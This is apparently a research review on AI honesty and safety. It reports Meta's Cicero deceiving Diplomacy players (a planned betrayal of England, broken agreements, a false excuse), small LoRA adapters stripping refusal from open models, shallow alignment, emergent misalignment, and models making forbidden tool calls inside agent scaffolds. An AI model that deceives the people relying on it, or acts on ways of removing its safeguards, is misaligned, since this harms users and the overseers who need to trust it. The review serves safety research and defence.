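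During play, the planner supplied the intents. It predicted what each player would do, chose the best move for Cicero, and passed that move to the dialogue model together with a useful move for the recipient. The model wrote candidate messages, and filters removed some of them. The planner recalculated the intents every time Cicero sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero played its latest intended move.

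To choose its own move, the planner maximised:

expected score + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here τ(a) is a frozen imitation model's estimate of the probability that a person would make move *a* after the same conversation. This term gave promises some weight, because people who agree to a move usually make it. Suppose that, after a conversation, the imitation model assigns keeping a promise 1,000 times the probability of breaking it. The penalty for breaking the promise, relative to keeping it, is then 0.003 · ln 1000, or about 0.021. An attack that raises Cicero's expected score by more than 2.1 percentage points outweighs this penalty. An average player's score is 14.3%, so a good opportunity could easily provide such a gain.

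The researchers used a smaller λ for Cicero's own move than for its predictions of other players, so the planner modeled other players as acting on their conversations more reliably than Cicero did. They wanted Cicero to be able to depart from the most human-like move when that move was poor. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives a good reason for this. A player could falsely write, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training games, such messages appeared only after a real agreement, so a program that merely imitated people might leave Paris undefended. The freedom to depart from human-like moves protected Cicero from such blunders, but it also let Cicero break its word.

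### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. They chose to base its messages on the move it intended to make, even though this could reveal its plans to an enemy. One filter removed messages that made the intended move seem less likely. On a small test set, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

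Members of the team defended this description in an online question-and-answer session in December 2022. Andrew Goff, replying from the team's shared account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, in that it meant its messages when it sent them and later changed its plan. Writing from the same account, "NB" added that Cicero always tried to maximise its own score, subject to the penalty for departing from human-like play.

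In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and reached the opposite conclusion. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this sequence, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England.

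They also report that Cicero, again playing as France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The two sides are partly using different definitions of deception. Meta's defence concerns whether each message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. A program that accurately announces each plan but drops it whenever a better one appears could meet Meta's standard and still be deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition.

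The North Sea game is a problem for Meta even by its own standard, although the transcript is not conclusive. The planner recalculated after every message, so it could in principle have switched to defending England and then back to attacking. Checking this would require knowing the intent behind each message.

Cicero may also have kept one plan throughout. Its intents were lists of moves, so training the dialogue model to match its messages to planned moves put little constraint on conditional promises, such as the one to defend England if someone invaded. England was deceived either way, and a player cannot safely rely on a promise that may change with the next message.

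Cicero could also mislead people by leaving things out. Another filter estimated how each candidate message would affect the other player's moves and removed messages that lowered Cicero's expected score, to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to the victim. The remaining messages could all be true and still leave the victim unprepared.

### What later games measured

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers built a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the moves each player made. People also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed were lies.

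The table combines their counts. The figures per player are the totals divided by the 99 places that Cicero filled and the 69 that people filled.

| | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per player per game | 205 | 107 |
| Broken commitments per 1,000 messages | 6.4 | 13.2 |
| Broken commitments per player per game | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Messages that human recipients believed were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

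Cicero broke its commitments about half as often per message as people did. But it sent almost twice as many messages, so each copy broke about as many commitments per game as each person did. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether Cicero's extra messages contained real commitments or only chatter.

The absolute numbers are unreliable because about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were false alarms, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also looked back only as far as the previous message and could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had promised a specific move. It would probably have missed the North Sea promise. The results are fair evidence that Cicero broke simple promises no more often than people, but they provide little evidence about the elaborate deceptions that Park and colleagues describe.

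People's suspicions are weak evidence too. The players knew that some opponents were programs and treated those opponents differently. Cicero received 69% of the players' messages but 86% of the messages they marked as lies. People were also poor at detecting one another's lies, correctly identifying only five in the 2,276 messages they exchanged.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the learned value function from Cicero's planner to help people notice deception during a negotiation. The function estimates how good a position or move is, and its estimates made some betrayals attractive to Cicero. The method uses the same kind of estimate to check whether another player's proposal is too good to be true.

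Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's success depended on its messages. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, they let three of the seven players communicate. Some sent normal messages, others only messages about moves, and others random messages from old games. The best setting added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, compared with random messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

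His remark is hard to reconcile with Meta's own ratings, in which most messages matched the plan. Still, if messages barely affected the score, Cicero gave up little by describing its plans accurately. Its record would then be weaker evidence of whether a system that could win by lying would stay honest. However, these games had no human players, and people may respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do.

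### Which part the honesty belonged to

Part of Cicero's honesty came from the way Meta trained the dialogue model. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with what amounts to a component swap, comparing the model with a version that saw the state of the game but not the planner's intents. Expert players rated unfiltered messages from both in 126 situations. With intents, 93% of the messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% without them. Training on intents therefore removed more than half of the inconsistencies.

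The false story about the girlfriend also came from the dialogue model. A list of planned moves doesn't include the reason a player was away, so the model produced the kind of excuse that people give. It had learned to report moves accurately, which is much narrower than learning to tell the truth in general.

Whether Cicero kept a promise depended on the planner. The dialogue model could describe a plan perfectly but could not make the planner follow it. A more accurate dialogue model would not have helped England in the North Sea game if the planner was switching between plans. A larger λ on Cicero's own moves would have helped, because it would have increased the penalty for breaking an agreement. With λ at 0.03 instead of 0.003, the penalty for the broken promise in the earlier calculation would be equivalent to 21 percentage points of expected score instead of 2.1.

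The matching swap would keep the dialogue model and replace the planner with one that must carry out whatever Cicero last promised. Neither Meta's experiments nor the later games included such a planner. It would probably break far fewer commitments, but other players could exploit it by getting a promise early in the turn and then attacking wherever that promise left Cicero exposed. A more practical planner might break a promise only after warning the other player. Cicero's planner had little incentive to do this because it modeled only how a message would affect the current turn and left out the damage a betrayal does to later cooperation.

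## Can a small trained adapter override a frozen model's safety training?

An adapter with less than 1% as many weights as the frozen model can remove nearly all of the model's refusals. Adapters of the same kind can also make an unsafe model refuse. Cicero's planner and dialogue model were separate programs, so researchers could ask which of them had broken a promise. An adapter is harder to separate from the frozen model because it adds its weights to the frozen ones inside the network.

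### How LoRA changes a frozen matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W₀, unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside it. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), a paper on restoring lost safety training, gives the combined output for an input *h* as:

W′h = W₀h + (α/r) · B A h

If W₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*. The number *r* is the adapter's *rank*, and α is a fixed scale. The adapter has r · (d + k) weights, and the frozen matrix has d · k. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the frozen matrix's 16,777,216. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192, or 0.05%.

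A rank-1 adapter measures how strongly the input matches one pattern and adds a second pattern to the output in proportion. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs. The rank limits how many patterns the adapter can use but not how strongly it uses them, because the numbers in B and A have no fixed limit during training, whereas a robot's correction is bounded.

A builder can keep the adapter in a separate file and detach it at any time, or add the product of B and A to W₀ permanently. Merging them produces an ordinary matrix, and nobody who receives only the merged model can tell which part of it was frozen during training.

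### The rank needed to match any model

In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) asked how large the rank must be before an adapted model can copy any target model exactly. Their simplest case is a network that only multiplies its input by L matrices in turn. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen ones. An adapter of rank R on each layer can change the product by a matrix of rank at most R · L, so the small ranks add up across layers. The smallest possible remaining error is

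σ_{RL+1}(E)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the *singular values* of E, the sizes of its independent parts in descending order. Suppose these sizes are 10, 3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network has two layers. Rank-1 adapters remove the two largest parts and leave an error of 0.1. The match is exact once R is at least the rank of E divided by L.

For ordinary networks with layers of equal width, Zeng and Lee prove that an exact match is possible when

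R ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of frozen model)

A frozen network of 32 layers, each 4,096 wide, could copy any 8-layer network of the same width with adapters of rank 1,024. For transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is enough to match any target of the same size. With an embedding size of 4,096, that rank is 2,048. An adapter of that rank has exactly as many weights as the matrix it modifies, so copying an arbitrary model this way doesn't reduce the number of weights to train.

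The theorem assumes that the adapter can change the network's biases, which are constants that each layer adds, and that the transformer lacks the skip connections that real ones have. It proves only that a suitable adapter exists, and training might not find it.

Overriding safety training takes far less than making the frozen model an exact copy of another model. The adapter can change only how the model responds to harmful requests and leave its grammar, its knowledge and nearly all of its other behavior alone. Zeng and Lee's bound also applies here, because the rank it requires depends on the difference between the frozen model and the target. In the simple network, if that difference, E, has rank 64 and there are 32 layers, an adapter of rank 2 is enough. How easily an adapter can remove refusal therefore depends on how simple the difference is between a model that refuses and one that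 doesn't.

### Six models after adaptation

In 2023, researchers showed that a little harmful fine-tuning removed refusal from open models and from closed models whose owners offered fine-tuning as a service, and that training an adapter was enough. They judged the models only by their answers. In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the models (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*). They adapted six safety-trained models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and counted an answer as a refusal only if it was coherent and explicitly declined. A separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. The ranges cover three training runs per model.

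| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Refusal after, lower layers frozen | Unsafe answers after | Unsafe answers after, lower layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
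| Yi-1.5-9B | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The adapted models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the adapted version. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmful one higher between 75% and 99.5% of the time. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts did so 83% to 85% of the time, and the probe did better in 67 of 72 comparisons.

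This is weaker evidence of surviving values than it sounds. Three of the models also exist in versions without safety training, and probes separated the same prompts 91% to 94% of the time in those versions, compared with 95% to 98% in the safety-trained ones. The distinction comes mainly from the original training on text, so its survival doesn't mean any safety training survived. Adaptation also shifted the probe's scores, so the cut-off that suited the original model gave at most 60% accuracy in 49 of the 72 cases.

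### Freezing the layers tied to refusal

A language model processes its input through a sequence of layers. To find where refusal had broken down, Lee and colleagues ran the original and adapted models on the same text and replaced the adapted model's internal state at one layer with the original's. This had little effect at early layers, but refusal suddenly returned at a certain depth, about halfway up in Llama. The layers above that point could still produce a refusal with the adapter's changes in place if they received the original model's state.

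Lee and colleagues tested a defence against harmful adaptation that freezes every layer up to that depth and lets the adapter change only the rest. Refusal still stayed near zero in all six models, as the table shows. An earlier method did something similar with a band of middle layers and largely preserved refusal, but its developers had tested it with ordinary instructions and backdoor data.

In Llama, the layer at which the original model's state restored refusal moved from about 15 to 27 or 28, well above the 18 frozen layers. With fewer layers to change, the adapter made larger changes in each. The researchers' method correctly located the first adapter's damage, but a second adapter could do the same damage elsewhere.

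Freezing part of a network limits what tuning the rest can make it do. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a randomly generated network stays frozen, no tuning of the later layers can make it match even a simple one-layer target. But a network that can no longer copy most other networks may still be able to comply with a harmful request. The relevant question for a builder is whether tuning can still reach any harmful policy, and it could reach many with half of Llama frozen.

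The last two columns of the table show that freezing the lower layers had a partial benefit. Unsafe answers became less common in every model, and in OLMo-2-13B they fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Freezing did not preserve refusal, but the share of answers that neither refused nor did harm rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these contained an explicit legal or ethical warning.

When the researchers allowed only the last one or two layers to change, four of the models still ended with refusal rates of 0% to 13%, but the two OLMo models ended with rates of 33% to 96%.

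### Where freezing does protect

Many people who weaken a model's safety training don't mean to. *CSULoRA* (2026) notes that even harmless user data can weaken it, and lists several methods meant to prevent this during ordinary adaptation. One adds a fixed safety module, and another penalises changes that would affect safety.

Freezing also helps here. When 5% of the data used to adapt Llama was harmful, the version with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, and the adapter learned its intended task. At 15% harmful data, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is accidentally a few percent harmful, but it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately chooses how much harmful data to include.

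Deleting the two largest independent parts of the adapter's change to each weight matrix restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% in four models, which suggests that a very low-rank change had caused most of the damage. But this repair became much less effective on Llama after longer training, and it failed completely against an attacker who knew about it. A warning system that inspected the adapter's weights caught only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair had failed.

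### The first few words

Safety training may itself have changed the model little, which would be one reason that small changes are enough to override it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave models without safety training the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

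| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B without safety training | Gemma-7B without safety training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training, token by token on harmful answers, and found that most of the KL divergence was in the first few tokens. The models could already complete a refusal before safety training, because text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, so the training only needed to make them start one.

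These models showed little self-correction. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the chance that the model would complete it harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000 and with compliance the other time, then continues as it began. An adapter can make the two openings equally likely by shifting their relative scores by ln 999, or about 6.9, without changing any later word's score. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful answers, its predictions for the first tokens changed most, and a few weight updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. They changed all of the model's weights, but an adapter can exploit the same weakness.

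Training produces this shortcut partly because it includes few examples of recovering from a harmful opening. People who write model refusals don't normally begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason as well. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 0.2 at the start of a refusal, the push is 0.8. If a word in the middle has a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01. More generally, the researchers assume that the untrained model gives each later token of a refusal a probability above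 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the probabilities at those positions, which measures how sensitive they are to changes in the weights, is then smaller than

C · √(2ε)

where C is a constant that depends on the network. As the model's confidence grows, ε shrinks and training has less and less effect on the later tokens.

The assumption is stronger than the measurements support. In two Llama models, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasonably point out that 0.5 is high when many words would fit, but the proof describes an ideal case. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, which further strengthens their training signal.

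### Deeper safety training

Safety training is shallow because of how developers train models, and they can change that. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed the words of an unsafe answer between its 20th and 100th tokens. Its method raised the average difference in log-probability from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 8,100 times less likely than in the model without safety training, instead of 27 times. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. The trained model diverges from the original throughout its answers to harmful requests and hardly at all elsewhere.

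Models already seem to have internal signals that deeper safety training could use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on, so a model could in principle detect what it was writing and stop. Still, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) described the safety training of current models as shallow. Its design has the model assess the conversation first and spreads the effects of training over that assessment.

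Deeper safety training helps most against someone who can influence how an answer begins. Someone who trains an adapter can influence every token, so deeper safety training would force the adapter to change more but wouldn't make an override impossible. Qi and colleagues got more protection against fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the first few tokens, but this works only if whoever runs the training applies the limit.

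### The refusal direction

The other explanation is that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, attributes this finding to Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that models stopped refusing harmful requests when the component along that direction was removed. Removing one direction from a matrix's output is a rank-1 change to the matrix, so the smallest possible adapter could in principle do it.

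A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or tend to decline wrongly. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, while others were missing information or asked for things the model couldn't do. The paper found a different direction for each set. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

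Yet pushing the model's activity along any of these directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob.

Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model almost never refused on safety grounds, but it still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from all the sets together suppressed every kind of refusal. Refusal therefore has a more complex internal structure than a single direction, but that structure gives little protection if one simple change can suppress most refusals.

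The refusal direction also doesn't fully explain what harmful adapters do. When Lee and colleagues wrote the original refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama, little refusal returned, so the adapter had disrupted more than that direction. Work on the refusal direction shows that a very small change can be enough to remove refusal, but it doesn't show what change a given adapter makes.

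### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Some adapters change behaviour that their training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Turner and colleagues then reproduced it with a single rank-1 adapter. Others found that different kinds of narrow training led to similar internal directions, and that features resembling a "toxic persona" controlled the behaviour. On this account, the adapter strengthens a character that the frozen model already learned to imitate from human writing, so it doesn't need to teach the model bad conduct in detail.

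In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned how robust the effect is. They kept the weights of Qwen2.5-14B frozen and trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters in alternating phases on risky and sound financial advice, starting with either one. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model judged the answers.

The researchers reproduced the effect. Forty examples of sound advice ended most of the misbehaviour, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. However, the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also looked for the sudden internal change that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, but found no consistent sign of it.

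Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may have overestimated how robust emergent misalignment is, but they don't deny that it exists. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly one kind of advice. For someone relying on a frozen model, the corrected result is in one way more worrying than the first, because a model that seemed cured turned out to be vulnerable to the next adapter.

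The adapted models gave bad answers to innocent questions, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong effect, so the misbehaviour was different from a loss of refusal. A builder who checked only whether the adapted model still refused harmful requests could have missed the problem.

### Adapters that add safety

Adapters can also restore a model's safety training. Training a model to reason at length often damages its safety training, and repairing the damage by retraining all the weights tends to make the model worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the *safety tax*. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, avoided most of this loss by using adapters to train models to refuse harmful requests. The adapters made three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights about as safe as full retraining did, and kept their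 scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the originals.

Rank-1 adapters were enough to override the safety training, whereas full retraining spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers. In the largest model, adapters on 16 of the 48 layers did nearly as well as adapters on all of them, as long as those 16 were in the middle.

The researchers explain the difference with a simplified model in which both the old skill and the new one are matrices. Full retraining fits the new task perfectly and forgets the old one. If the adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, its error on the old task is at most about

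C · Δ / D

Here C is the smallest error that full retraining would leave on the old task, and D is the old skill's *intrinsic dimension*, a measure of how many directions the skill is spread over. Excess rank does damage because training uses it to erase parts of the old skill that count as noise in the new task. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the builder chooses rank 4, so the excess rank Δ is 3. The old skill then loses at most about 2.5% of C if D is 118.5, but could lose as much as 19% if D is 15.5.

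According to the theory, adapters work best when the added behaviour is simple and the existing ability is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, whose main ability was following instructions. The adapter offered no good compromise between safety and usefulness on this model. They suggest that following instructions is less complex than reasoning, though the model also differed from the others in size. Their safety tests did not include jailbreaks.

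*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on adapters and full models trained only on harmful requests and safe responses. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on one benchmark and the score on a general knowledge test.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, original model | 40.1% | 18.3% | 56.7% |
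| Jailbreaks, with adapter | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Jailbreaks, full retraining | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Knowledge, original model | 70.4 | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| Knowledge, with adapter | 69.5 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Knowledge, full retraining | 67.2 | 9.3 | 6.3 |

Full retraining stopped almost every jailbreak, but two of the models became nearly useless on the knowledge test and often refused harmless instructions. The models with adapters were slightly less safe than the fully retrained models but kept most of their knowledge. Mou and colleagues found that the adapters' changes lay largely in directions that the original weights used little, which may be why they interfered so little with that knowledge. The training method also mattered, since an adapter trained on pairs of better and worse answers reduced successful jailbreaks on Qwen only to 29.4%.

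They also added safety in three rounds, as a company might when it discovers new jailbreaks. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the model's knowledge score dropped by less than one point. *LSSF* (2026) extracted the main low-rank part of a model's safety training and added it to fine-tuned models that had become unsafe, which restored much of their safety.

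### Safety that can be switched on and off

Krishna and colleagues tested their side networks on Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training. A side network produces its own scores for each possible next token, and the system combines them with the frozen model's scores:

λ · (frozen model's scores) + (1 − λ) · (side network's scores)

The operator can change λ while the system is running. Suppose the frozen model scores complying 2 points above refusing, and the side network scores complying 6 points below refusing. If those are the only two options, the system complies 88% of the time with λ at 1, 60% with λ at 0.8, 12% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0.

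The best setting of one such side network, when applied to every request, cut the model's score on a benchmark of harmful requests by 45% and kept 91% of its score on ordinary conversation. The researchers then added a classifier that used the frozen model's internal activity to switch on the side network only for unsafe requests. With the classifier, the harmful score fell by 93% and the system kept 98% of its conversation score, with less than 2% extra computation. A conventional LoRA adapter reduced the harmful score by the same amount but kept only 90% of the conversation score.

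In this design, the original model answers any harmful request that the classifier misses. Safety is also easy to remove, since anyone who controls the system can set λ to 1.

### Where the disposition sits

Adapters have both weakened and strengthened the safety behavior of Llama-3.1-8B. One lowered its refusal rate from above 90% to zero, and another cut successful jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.5%. The frozen weights were identical in both cases, so the comparison amounts to swapping the adapter, and the model's behavior changed with it.

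Both adapters drew on the frozen model's abilities to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, finish a refusal once it has begun, and write a harmful answer. The model's disposition lies in a comparatively small change to the weights that determines which of these abilities it uses. Ordinary safety training makes such a change before the developer freezes the weights. Freezing preserves that change exactly, but the model's behavior depends on the sum of the frozen weights and the adapter, and the adapter can outweigh what safety training added.

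A safety adapter has to work on every harmful request, including kinds that its developers never considered, while someone removing refusal may need only one harmful answer. The tests also differ, so one can't compare a refusal rate of zero directly with a jailbreak rate of 0.5%. If the disposition that a safety adapter adds is as simple as the experiments suggest, a later adapter could probably reverse it with just as little training.

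Whoever trains the last adapter therefore largely controls the model's disposition. A company that runs its own model can decide which adapters to allow and test each combination, though the model's behavior can also drift through stored memory with no change to the weights. Once the company releases the weights for download, it loses that control, and its safety results cover only the model it tested, not the many others that people can make from those weights.

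## Does a model that refuses in chat still refuse inside an agent scaffold?

A model that refuses in chat often doesn't refuse inside an agent scaffold. The scaffold changes what the model reads and what it can do, even though the model's weights stay frozen. When researchers gave tools to five open models, the models made forbidden tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. In other tests, common scaffolds hardly changed the models' safety scores, and some made a frozen model safer.

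### What changes for the model

A chat model usually receives a person's whole request and answers in text. A scaffold typically adds a list of tools, with their names and arguments, and the model can reply with a *tool call*, a structured instruction that the scaffold carries out. Developers do most safety training on text answers, so a model's tendency to refuse may not carry over to tool calls.

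A scaffold may also split up the task, so that a worker model receives a sub-question without the original request or the answer's intended use. Pieces that each look harmless can add up to a harmful whole, as the incidents in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* illustrate.

The scaffold's instructions also matter. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six leading models tools and harmful requests, and varied only a few sentences at the end of the instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of runs when told to check that each action was authorised, but in only 16% when told to call tools first and proactively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 95% to 74%.

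### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The models answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- In *ReAct*, the model reasons, may call a simple tool such as a calculator, reads the result and continues.
- In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it.
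- In *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

The questions tested for social bias, acceptance of common misconceptions and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They also tested whether models refused unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones.

When the models answered directly, 75.9% of their answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

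The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks because the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with detailed records. In the others, they answered in a single step, much as they would have without a scaffold.

The multi-agent scaffold also caused a large change on some questions, despite its small average effect. Adding a critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, but raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% where the right answer was "unknown". The critic seems to have made the models more cautious whether or not caution was appropriate.

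### The missing answer options

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold, 75 of which arrived with options. The workers in any one position received those options for no more than five questions. The final step received the original question again, but it was combining answers from workers that had never been given the options.

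To measure the effect, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and instructed the workers to consider them. Five models then answered 200 questions about bias and misconceptions.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
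| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the lost safe answers across the five models. Some of that recovery may have come from the added instruction.

Much of the measured loss therefore came from workers answering a different question from the one on the test. A company that sends its customers' questions through such a scaffold would still get worse answers, but the loss is weak evidence about whether the model kept its disposition to refuse.

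### Why two models moved in opposite directions

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had almost no average effect because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of its direct answers but only 32.2% of its map-reduce answers, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The sub-questions may explain part of the difference. A keyword search found the user's politics, values or stated opinions in the sub-questions for 50.4% of Opus's items and 25.8% of Llama's. Llama resisted the user 35.8% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out and 12.4% of the time when they included them, which is close to its rate without a scaffold. Splitting the question may have hidden the user's opinion from most of Llama's workers, while Opus more often passed it on. Gringras presents this analysis as exploratory, and the final step in both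 systems still received the user's opinion.

The scaffold also made the five models tested more alike in sycophancy. The gap between the most and least sycophantic was 38 points when they answered directly and 16 points under map-reduce, so the choice of frozen model mattered less on this test inside the scaffold than outside it.

Gringras attributes only 0.5% of the variation across all results to the scaffold, compared with 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. As in Lewontin's argument about genes and environments, the 0.5% describes only the mix of models and tests studied. A builder can't use it to predict how a scaffold will affect their chosen model.

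### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested more directly whether refusal carries over to tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. One version made a request in ordinary chat, another made it with tools available, and the third added jailbreak-style pressure. Half the requests were harmful. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval.

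The last two columns of the table count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to a forbidden call | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

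Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but the gap between chat and agent refusal rates was more than twice as large for Qwen. Most of the gap was present even without added pressure.

Command R's low figure is partly due to how rarely it uses tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

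The prompts with tools named the tools to use, while the chat prompts didn't mention any, so the gap combines the effect of having tools with the effect of different wording. The models are also fairly small by current standards, and the experiment stopped at the first reply, so it can't show what they would have done over many steps.

### A weaker signal for refusal

Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along each model's refusal direction, the internal pattern discussed in connection with adapters. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models. It also predicted behaviour fairly well. When a run with a forbidden call was compared with a run without one, the run with the call had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

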